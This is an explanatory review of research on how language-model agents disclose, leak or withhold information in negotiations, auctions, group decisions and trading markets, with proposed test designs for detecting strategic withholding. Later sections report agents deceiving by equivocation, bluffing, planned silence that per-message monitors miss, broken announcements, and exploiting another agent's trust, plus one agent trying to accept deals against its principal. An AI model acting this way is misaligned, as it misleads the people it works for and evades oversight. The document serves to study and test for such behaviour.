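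All of this requires agents to read each other's programs and to be sure that the program they read is the one that will act. The program may also contain the private information. One suggestion is to put copies of the agents in a secure box, where they inspect each other's code and report only the resulting decisions. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything that another agent had refused to disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that present AI systems and human institutions lack the necessary transparency, and that independently trained neural networks may be unable to understand each other's commitments.

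Two simpler remedies are often available. A designer should first try to separate the useful evidence from the dangerous part, because ordinary unravelling would be enough if country 2 could prove its strength without exposing the weak point. A marketplace that both sides trust could also hold the evidence and release it once both have accepted the terms.

### Ten models in three markets

Erdogan and colleagues tested how much language-model agents should know about each other. They used ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, told each agent to maximise its own gain, and mostly had each model deal with copies of itself. They put true information into the prompts, so they measured the effects of having information, not of choosing to reveal it.

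In the trading market, two agents exchanged units of two resources and could send up to eight messages. In the bargaining market, a buyer and a seller haggled over one item. In the double auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was high enough.

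At the lowest level of disclosure, agents knew only their own values or costs. With coarse disclosure, they also knew more about the other participants: in trade, how the other side ranked the two resources; in bargaining, whether a worthwhile deal existed; and in auctions, the order of buyers by value and sellers by cost. With full disclosure, they knew all the exact figures.

| Market and measure | Model | Coarse | Full |
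|---|---|---|---|
| Trade: share of possible gains | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction: share of possible gains | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Bargaining: score from 0 to 1 | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
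| | GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

Full disclosure hurt most in auctions, where it reduced gains for nine of the ten models. The agents' prices still ranked them correctly, and for every model, the pairs that the auction formed could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains. But with every model, sellers asked for more above their costs than they did with coarse information, and with nine models, buyers bid further below their values. As in the earlier game where one buyer and one seller name prices at the same time, worthwhile deals fail when both sides push too far. An agent that knows the other side's limit knows how far it could push, but not how far the other side will push at the same time. The losses were largest where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a wide margin.

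A chance to respond reduces this risk. In bargaining with full information, Claude Opus 5.5's agreements scored 0.24 when the agents could exchange two messages and 0.92 when they could exchange six. With six messages, full disclosure improved the overall score for seven of the ten models.

The bargaining score is 1 for an equal split, low for a lopsided deal, and 0 for no deal, so it can fall even when agents reach more agreements. Full disclosure raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100%, but its score fell to 0.17 because the agent that moved first took most of the gain. Grok sellers got 98.7% of the gain when they moved first and 17.4% when they responded. Since the price only divides a fixed gain, a designer who cares only about total gains would prefer full disclosure here, while one who also cares about fairness would not.

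The results came from 30 to 90 negotiations or auctions per model at each level. The confidence intervals reflect differences between markets but not variation in a model's responses to the same prompt. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, so designers should repeat the comparison with the models and settings they plan to use.

### Why a ranking can be enough

Exact values let agents calculate how much each would gain from a trade, which they can't do from rankings alone. In an example using values from Erdogan and colleagues' trading markets, agent A has three units of X and one of Y, and agent B has one of X and three of Y. A values each unit of X at 45 and each unit of Y at 55, while B values them at 95 and 5. The rankings are enough to show that each agent prefers the good the other has more of. The exact values also show that if A swaps its three units of X for B's three units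 of Y, A gains 30 and B gains 270, and that the total of 300 is the highest possible.

If A knows B's exact values, it can work out that B would gain 80 by giving up all three units of Y for one unit of X. A would gain 120 from that trade instead of 30, but their combined gain would fall to 200. A couldn't tell from a ranking alone whether B would accept such an unequal exchange.

Agents bargained more aggressively when they had the figures. In markets where the second agent had more room to exploit the first, GPT-6 Sol's agents made 1.50 counteroffers per negotiation that raised their own gain but reduced the total, compared with 0.63 when they had coarse information. The second agent gained 11.1 percentage points of the possible total, and the first lost 22.5.

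Weaker traders benefited from full disclosure because they had been missing good trades. Claude Sonnet 5 also pushed harder in some negotiations, but better proposals outweighed this. Full disclosure also helps when negotiations are more complex. With ten resources, agents have to work out which ones are worth exchanging, and a ranking helps much less with that. In that setting, full disclosure increased the gains for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged. GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%.

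Conversation can partly replace disclosure. In a comparison of only six markets, raising the limit from two messages to twelve increased GPT-5.1's share by 30.6 percentage points when agents knew only their own values, and by 2.8 points under full disclosure. A designer could therefore start with rankings and a high message limit, and add exact figures only if agents still overlook good trades.

### Telling a mediator instead

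A mediator can use exact figures to find a good trade without giving either agent the means to exploit the other. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models in 30 two-resource markets. A third copy of the model, told to maximise the total gain, proposed one trade, and each agent privately accepted or rejected it.

The best level of disclosure depended on whether agents negotiated directly or through a mediator. In direct negotiation, all four models gained more with coarse information than with full information. The mediator did best with full information and came close to the maximum. With less information, direct negotiation did better than mediation because the agents could learn from each other as they talked, while the mediator had to base its proposal on what it already knew. The mediator also had a different goal and procedure, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect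 of who holds the information.

The researchers gave the mediator the true valuations. A real mediator would have to ask for them, and would still face the Myerson-Satterthwaite loss unless it could check the answers.

### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent that learns its counterpart's priorities does not always exploit them. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had pairs of Qwen3-235B agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition and scored each side from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal deal.

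Giving only the seller this information raised the buyer's average score from 0.650 to 0.719 and lowered the seller's from 0.446 to 0.402. Based on the standard errors, the buyer's improvement was probably real, but the seller's loss is less certain. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%.

In their reasoning, the sellers correctly identified many of the buyer's priorities from the list, but they tended to grant what the buyer wanted without getting anything in return. In sedan sales, the final price depended much more on the first price either agent named than on how much the two cared about price. The researchers then required the agents to name a concession and a demand in every offer. When both sides had the lists, this requirement increased the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and did not make the deals more efficient.

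This seems to conflict with the aggressive behaviour that Erdogan and colleagues saw under full disclosure, but both the models and the tasks differed. With exact values and a single price, an agent can find the most favourable acceptable offer by simple arithmetic. A ranked list of ten terms requires a plan over several rounds, which the Qwen agents did not manage. Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with only one other model, DeepSeek-R1, so a designer should not assume that newer agents will be equally harmless.

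### Agents that reveal what they should keep private

Agents also have to keep to a disclosure policy throughout a negotiation. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 200 invented negotiations, such as one over a renewable energy project, each with three to seven agents. Every agent had private facts that affected which agreement it could accept. In one condition, the prompt listed what the agent must not disclose and the penalties for disclosing it. In the other, the agent had to work out for itself what was sensitive. GPT-5 then judged which private facts a reader could infer from the transcript.

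| Share of private facts revealed | Prompt lists them | Prompt does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.0% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.6% | 35.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.5% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4 | 56.0% | 61.4% |

Most of these were partial leaks. With explicit instructions, agents fully disclosed only 5% to 10% of their private facts, but a counterpart that reasons well can sometimes work out a fact from a hint. The judge may also have made mistakes, and all five models are now old. A designer should worry most about how little the instructions helped.

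Agents that revealed more tended to satisfy more of the task's requirements, partly because Juneja and colleagues made the private facts essential to the solution. Still, training agents to say less could lose them deals, and might make them withhold evidence in group tasks where they should share it.

Keeping the most damaging facts out of the agent's prompt is safer. For the buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000, a separate program could store the higher figure and report to the agent only whether a given offer is acceptable. The agent could not then reveal the figure directly, although a counterpart might still infer something from which offers it accepted. The same program could block deals that would leave the principal worse off. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept 13 such deals in Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining market, and only the experiment's safeguards stopped them.

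### What an agent owes its own principal

More disclosure can increase total gains and still harm one of the principals. An operator might accept that, but an agent should not volunteer its principal's limit just because the system would benefit. In the auctions, full disclosure usually also reduced total gains, so the operator could not justify it on that basis.

The case for disclosing exact figures is strongest when the possible gain is small. Only a narrow range of prices will then suit both sides, so a principal has little to lose by disclosing. When Erdogan and colleagues paired different models with each other, full disclosure raised the average score of all six pairings by 7.7 to 77.7 points out of 100 if the possible gain was at most 15. If it was above 35, the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 scored 13.3 to 28.4 points lower with full disclosure, while the other three scored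 slightly higher.

Letting each principal choose whether to disclose its limit can also expose those who stay silent. If only principals with little to lose disclose, counterparts will learn to treat silence as a sign of a generous limit. An operator can protect the others by running the same coarse check for everyone, such as privately comparing the two sides' limits and announcing only whether a deal is possible. This still depends on principals stating their limits honestly and on the operator using them for nothing else. Before an agent bargains, its principal should therefore know which facts the operator will collect, who will see them and in how much detail, and should be able to refuse.

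## Testing whether agents withhold what they know

A sponsor that has chosen its deadlines, rewards and disclosure rules still has to check whether agents pass on what they know. A transcript is rarely enough to tell, because an agent that never mentions a test report may have overlooked it, misread it, assumed that everyone had seen it, or kept it back to profit later. Changing the rewards would help only in the last case.

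An agent that withholds evidence strategically adjusts how much it discloses to what it stands to gain. A tester can keep the agent's evidence the same, change how much it gains by hiding that evidence, and see whether it discloses a different amount. If the agent stays equally silent whatever the reward, its silence probably has another cause, although it may have learned to withhold evidence in training and kept the habit.

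### A test with assigned signals

The tester has to know what each agent had before it can tell what the agent left out, so it supplies the evidence itself:

1. Write questions with known answers that agents cannot look up. For each question, prepare a shared briefing and one private signal per agent.
2. Deal out the signals at random. In half of the runs, reverse one of them, so that a favourable test report becomes unfavourable. If the agent's messages and forecasts stay the same, it has not passed the signal on.
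3. Show each signal to a separate copy of the agent and ask what it implies. This catches failures to notice or understand a signal without reminding the agent in the discussion to share it.
4. Run the process as the sponsor intends to use it, then run four comparison arms on the same questions.

The table describes the arms, with invented scores to show how to read them.

| Arm | What the tester changes | Correct answers |
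|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Nothing | 50% |
| Single report | Each agent reports once, in a fixed order | 58% |
| Shared reward | All agents earn the same payment, which depends on the group's answer | 62% |
| Compulsory disclosure | Software sends every private signal to every agent at the start | 86% |
| All evidence to one agent | One agent works alone with every signal | 90% |

The score is 12 points higher under the shared reward than under the ordinary process because agents no longer benefit from hiding evidence. The next 24 points are lost because agents fail to pass on evidence even though they would gain by sharing it. The last 4 are lost when the group combines its evidence. If the lone agent had also scored 50%, the problem would have been that the questions were too hard.

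The 8-point gain from single reports suggests that agents had been saving evidence for later turns. This gain overlaps with the 12-point gain from the shared reward, so the tester should not add them. Single reports also stop agents from revising their answers, which could lower the score for an unrelated reason. To separate these effects, the tester can try single reports with both individual and shared rewards. If single reports help only with individual rewards, the incentive to delay is the likely cause.

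A shared reward may change nothing because agents ignore what the prompt says about payment. The tester can check this by adding a few runs in which an agent is explicitly told to hide its signal. If the measures miss that agent, they would also miss a subtler one. Agents may also fail to help even when they lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies this problem in an environment where the instructions also ask agents to help.

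Detecting small differences takes many questions. With independent questions in each arm, a tester needs about 265 per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 62%, and about 1,030 per arm for the difference between 86% and 90%. Using the same questions in every arm should reduce these numbers.

### Three measures of withholding

The accuracy lost to undisclosed signals is the score of a forecast made from all the signals minus the score of one made from only the disclosed signals. A single forecaster from outside the group should make both forecasts. Suppose three agents have signals about a product launch that are each right 80% of the time. One signal is favourable and two are unfavourable, but only the agent with the favourable signal speaks. The chance of an on-time launch is 0.8 given the disclosed signal and 0.2 given all three. Under the logarithmic rule,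 the silence lowers the score by 0.83 nats on average. The missing evidence may be misleading on a single question, so the tester has to average over many questions.

If the group's own forecast scores worse than the outside forecast made from the disclosed signals, the agents received evidence that they did not use. This problem is separate from withholding, and more disclosure will not fix it.

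The disclosure delay is the number of turns between an agent learning a signal and disclosing it. The tester should report the median delay together with the share of signals that agents never disclosed, because leaving those signals out would make the agents that withhold the most appear to disclose quickly.

The last-turn jump is the rise in disclosure when an agent has no further chance to profit from secrecy. A tester can calculate it by comparing disclosure on the same turn in two sets of runs, one where that turn is the agent's last and one where it isn't. Only signals the agent has not disclosed before that turn should count. Comparing the last turn with earlier turns in the same run is less reliable, because agents may become more open over time for other reasons.

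All three measures require a clear record of what each agent disclosed. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) numbers each private note and asks agents in every round for a public answer and any notes they want to disclose. One of its tasks is a hiring decision in which every note is an equally weighted point in favour of a candidate, so an agent is very unlikely to misunderstand what a note implies. However, asking for notes in every round also reminds agents to share, so they may disclose more than in ordinary conversation.

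Counting disclosures can miss vague reports. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which impostors try to avoid detection by the other players. The language-model agents deceived mainly by equivocating rather than lying outright, and this rarely helped them win. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a sustainability game said they would do with what they then did. Without permission to lie, the agents were dishonest in 44% of their declarations, mostly through bluffing and diversion. The tester can measure how much a vague report reveals by giving it to the outside forecaster and seeing how far the forecast moves towards the one that the full signal would support.

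### Agents that stay silent with nothing to gain

HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions, shows how much evidence agents can leave out even when they have no strategic motive. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) bases it on the hidden profile, a design social psychologists have used since the 1980s. In a hidden profile, the facts everyone shares point to a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by pooling the facts that individual members hold.

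In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. The shared briefing makes East Town and West City look attractive. One agent knows that the river level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Either fact alone sounds harmless, but together they rule out West City. The other two private facts rule out the tunnel to East Town, which leaves North Hill. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

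Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and 98.1% with full information. Human groups scored 38.5% after discussion and 60.4% with full information on the three tasks they were given.

Li and colleagues then ran something close to the compulsory-disclosure arm on 18 of the tasks, using software to add all of an agent's information to its first message. They also tried two milder remedies, which are included in the table.

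| Correct answers on 18 tasks | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange of facts, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Software discloses everything | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could combine the evidence once they had it, and they had no separate payoff to protect, so the failure was in sharing it with one another. *Multi-Agent LLMs Fail to Explore Each Other* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes agents' interactions as short-sighted and polarised. A sponsor that finds undisclosed evidence should therefore rule out a communication failure of this kind before it redesigns the rewards.

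Telling agents to share is a poor substitute for making disclosure automatic. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 36.7% when the prompt warned them that members had different information and 46.7% when it told them to share everything. In the compulsory-disclosure arm, a tester should therefore use software to enforce sharing. Otherwise agents will still withhold some information, and the tester will mistake this for difficulty combining evidence.

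GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that its agents usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them, so the 30.1% doesn't estimate how often ordinary groups fail. Results also vary greatly between subsets of the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.9% on three tasks in one experiment, 17.3% on the set of 18 and 55.0% on all 65.

### Drawing the evidence out

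The structured exchange in the table takes little effort to set up and doesn't require anyone to know which facts are missing. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts that matter to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting.

Adding an agent instructed to argue against the others worked less consistently. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% on three tasks but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

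A fixed procedure also cannot adapt when one agent still has something to say. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller that reads the discussion and chooses what happens next. Before each message, every agent states a probability for each option. If the group grows more confident without new evidence, the controller can ask the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading answer. If messages get repetitive, it can ask the agent that has spoken least for a new fact. On HiddenBench-style tasks with 12 models, the controller improved accuracy over fixed and unstructured discussion, and the groups sometimes did better than agents that had all the evidence from the start.

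Consilience also has a statistical guarantee about the controller's choices, though not about the group's answer. It limits how far a chosen step can fall short of the best available step, as scored by a formula that combines uncertainty, disagreement, repetition and similar quantities. To check this, the system has to simulate each possible step before taking one, so the shorter conversation may still need a lot of computing.

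Another approach is to train agents to share. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes how Qwen3-8B, a small open model, handled a HiddenBench task before and after such training. In the task, a warehouse called Central Depot looks best from the shared briefing, but private facts reveal a flood risk and a destroyed generator. After training, agents brought up crucial private facts in the first round, and an agent that had first recommended Central Depot switched to the correct site by the fifth. This single case illustrates the aim of the training but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

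In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) found that discussion procedures drawn from research on human groups improved models' results only modestly. They compared 500 human group chats with discussions among small and medium-sized open models, mainly on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over. The models followed majorities more than people did, settled on an answer earlier, and were more likely never to mention a card that only one member had picked. Changing the discussion may have helped less than in HiddenBench because everyone in the card puzzle sees the same problem, so sharing more adds opinions but no missing facts.

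### Three traders and one price

Unlike the agents in HiddenBench, the three agents in Galanis's experiment had a reason to compete, because they traded in a market that used the logarithmic scoring rule. Three yes-or-no signals, such as whether sales in a certain country would exceed a target, determined whether a company's profits would pass £1 million or a similar threshold. The agents traded in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds, so each had one, two or three turns.

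The experiment combined four information structures, three market lengths, three opening prices, two prompts about strategy, and markets with and without public comments. Twelve teams, drawn from eight models, traded in all 144 combinations. Including a few accidental repeats, the first wave in January 2026 produced 1,772 markets. In April, Galanis ran another 576 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

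The contracts were separable in every structure, so fully rational traders would eventually have reached the right price. The last two columns show how often the final price came within 0.1 of the truth.

| Structure | The contract pays if | Median price of the correct outcome, January | Four strongest January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two signals are yes | Nearly 1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
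| Medium | All three are yes (one is no) | Nearly 1 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are yes (and they are) | 0.73 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes (all three are) | 0.50 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the first three structures, each trader sees one signal. In the very hard one, each sees the other two traders' signals but not its own, as in a well-known puzzle about people who can see everyone's face but their own. Suppose Alice trades first and sees two yeses. Her own signal will decide the outcome, so she sets the price at 0.50. She would have set it at 0 if she had seen two noes, so everyone now knows that Bob or Carol has a yes. Bob also sees two yeses and leaves the price unchanged. If Carol's signal had been a no, he would have known that his own was a yes and could have moved the price to the correct value. Carol can infer from his inaction that her signal is a yes.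 She then knows that all three signals are yeses and should move the price to 0.

Bob's inaction here reveals decisive evidence, but Carol fails to work out what it means. A tester who saw only the flat price might wrongly suspect Bob of withholding that evidence.

In this structure, stronger models made a different kind of mistake but not fewer mistakes overall. Across all the January teams, 30.3% of very hard markets closed within 0.1 of the wrong answer and 37.6% closed near 0.5. In April, the figures were 10.4% and 66.0%. A sponsor would prefer a price near 0.5 to one close to the wrong answer, but would still not learn the right answer from it.

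### Prompts and comments that changed little

Public comments, extra rounds and the strategic prompt, which told traders to think ahead, had no significant effect on accuracy. Galanis measures error as minus the logarithm of the price of the correct outcome, which averaged 5.2 because a few markets were badly wrong. The experiment could reliably detect only changes in this average of at least about 0.8 from comments, 2.0 from market length and 1.1 from the strategic prompt, so it cannot rule out smaller effects.

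Theory predicts that comments will make no difference because the price should reach the truth without them. In the two harder structures, the price often did not reach the truth, so honest comments could have helped. The three signals together always determined the answer, and each trader could disclose its own in a few words. The lack of an average benefit therefore looks more like a sign that traders did not share or use what they knew than evidence for the theory.

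Galanis looked for hoarding by comparing each trader's public comment with its private justification. Private messages averaged 83.5 words and public ones 40, and the private ones were longer on average in 99% of markets. The strategic prompt widened the gap by less than one word.

In a second wave of 1,728 markets, traders first read a summary of the earlier results. Accuracy did not improve, but the gap grew by about 15 words, and the odds of a more concealing comment were 2.4 times as high. The summary included the finding that comments had no effect on accuracy, so traders may have concluded that comments were not worth the effort. That would make them less forthcoming without making them more strategic.

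### Disclosure in rounds 3, 6 and 9

Galanis also had a language model judge whether each comment revealed the trader's signal, avoided it or misstated it. The traders were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, which looks like the jump in openness from an agent that has held back its evidence until its last turn. To test this, the table uses the estimates from both January waves to show how much lower the odds of a more concealing comment were than in round 1.

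| Round and trader | Three-round markets | Six-round markets | Nine-round markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, Bob | 35% (last turn) | 31% | 32% |
| 3, Carol | 47% (last turn) | 50% | 48% |
| 4, Alice | | 24% (last turn) | 11% |
| 5, Bob | | 13% (last turn) | 15% |
| 6, Carol | | 40% (last turn) | 46% |
| 7, Alice | | | 17% (last turn) |
| 8, Bob | | | 6% (last turn) |
| 9, Carol | | | 38% (last turn) |

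An agent that plans ahead would be more open at its last turn. In rounds 3 and 6, Carol was at least as open when she had another turn left as when she did not. Bob was not meaningfully more open at his last turn in markets of any length. Alice was more open in round 4 when it was her last turn, but the difference could be due to chance.

Galanis suggests that traders reacted to the numbers three, six and nine because the prompts mentioned them as market lengths. But Carol always trades in rounds three, six and nine, so the pattern might instead come from her trading third. Neither explanation involves traders planning around their remaining turns. The three-round markets also serve as a single-report condition, because each trader has only one turn. Traders in those markets were about as secretive as traders in the same round of longer markets, who could expect to profit later.

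One weakness of this test is that comments earned nothing, so a trader at its last turn had no financial reason to reveal its signal. A sponsor can run a better test by looking for the jump in paid forecasts, because an agent that has been saving evidence must use it at its last turn or lose the payment.

### Planned silence

*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, provides stronger evidence of deliberate withholding. Four GPT-5.4 agents spent ten rounds in a simulated world with a shared settlement that used up one unit of food and one of water per round. Agents could see only what happened in their own region. Each round, an agent wrote a private plan, optionally sent messages, and then chose an action such as gathering or depositing supplies. No prompt mentioned deception, honesty or strategy.

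The researchers changed only the agents' goals. In one condition, all four agents had to keep the settlement alive. In another, each had to finish with the most resources. A third condition mixed these goals with a goal of exploring every region. The researchers ran each condition 50 times, which gave 6,000 observations, each of one agent in one round.

| | All want the settlement to survive | All compete |
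|---|---|---|
| Deceptive messages | 28.65% | 21.65% |
| Rounds with planned deception | 4.75% | 24.65% |
| Rounds with unplanned deception | 20.10% | 6.15% |

Competitive agents planned to deceive about five times as often as cooperative agents, although the cooperative agents look worse when judged by their messages alone. Across the three conditions, 61% to 93% of rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message, because the agent carried out its plan by saying nothing. Even at 61%, competitive agents deliberately kept quiet in about 15% of all their rounds. A monitor that checks messages one by one would miss these rounds.

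The comparison works much like the shared-reward arm. Agents in the same world planned to withhold more when their goals conflicted, as we would expect if withholding were strategic but not if the agents were simply failing to communicate.

The high rate of deceptive messages among cooperative agents partly reflects a strict definition of deception. In *The Structure of Deception*, Shi (2026) explains that the classifier compared each message with what the sender had personally seen. An agent that passed on a true report about a region it had never visited therefore counted as fabricating. Cooperative agents have more reason to relay such reports, and more of them to relay as a game goes on. This could explain some of their higher rate and some of the two- to sevenfold rise in fabrication from early to late rounds, which the paper links to dwindling supplies.

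When agents have to speak, they can deceive by announcing one action while planning another. In *When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, agents wrote a private plan, could announce an action publicly, and then chose what to do. In the games with the most deception, the private plan already included the deception for more than 90% of broken announcements. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so they do not prove that agents who lie when they must speak would withhold information if allowed to stay silent. But they give testers a reason to include both runs in which agents may stay silent and runs in which they must make a statement.

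### How much the measures can prove

The difference in length between a trader's private justifications and its public comments is weak evidence that it is withholding information. A justification has to explain a trade and a comment does not, so the justification will usually be longer even if the trader hides nothing. A hundred-word comment can also omit a signal that four words could have fully disclosed. A tester who has assigned the signals can check whether each one appears in the public comments.

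A language model can do that checking, but it makes mistakes. In Shi's study, a keyword search for planned deception produced about 94% false positives, and a model acting as judge reduced this to below 5%. Galanis's judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the traders, so it may have shared some of their misunderstandings. A tester should label a sample of messages by hand and correct the judge's total. If a judge catches 90% of withheld signals but also flags 5% of disclosed ones, and it flags 20% overall, the true rate is

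(0.20 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 17.6%.

The correction is valid only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors in every arm. Agents may write more tersely when they compete, so the hand-labelled sample should include messages from each arm.

When an agent withholds information by sending no message, its private plan may be the only sign that the silence was deliberate. This is the least visible form of withholding, and plans are the least certain evidence. What agents write also depends on what the tester asks for. In Shi's one-shot games, agents who broke a promise usually wrote nothing to show they knew they were breaking it. In the repeated games, where agents were asked for a plan first, they often wrote that they intended to deceive. Reasoning that contains no scheming therefore proves little, and a written scheme may be partly a result of the request for a plan. If an agent discloses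 more or less when only the reward changes, that is better evidence, because it does not rely on the agent's own account.

Asking the other agents is no better a test. In mixed groups in the repeated games, Llama 4 Maverick's trust in Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 2.08 to 3.27 on a five-point scale while Claude was exploiting it. Claude had become more likely to do what it announced, but the choices it announced were selfish.

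Most of these results come from models that newer ones have replaced. HiddenBench tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and the analysis of traders' comments covers only the January models, some of them very small. More capable models will not necessarily fix the problem. GPT-5 variants did not substantially outperform GPT-4.1 Mini on HiddenBench, and the April traders did no better than the January ones in the hardest market. A more capable agent may also be better at judging when silence is profitable. A sponsor should therefore repeat at least the ordinary, shared-reward and compulsory-disclosure arms whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the payment rule, with new questions each time.
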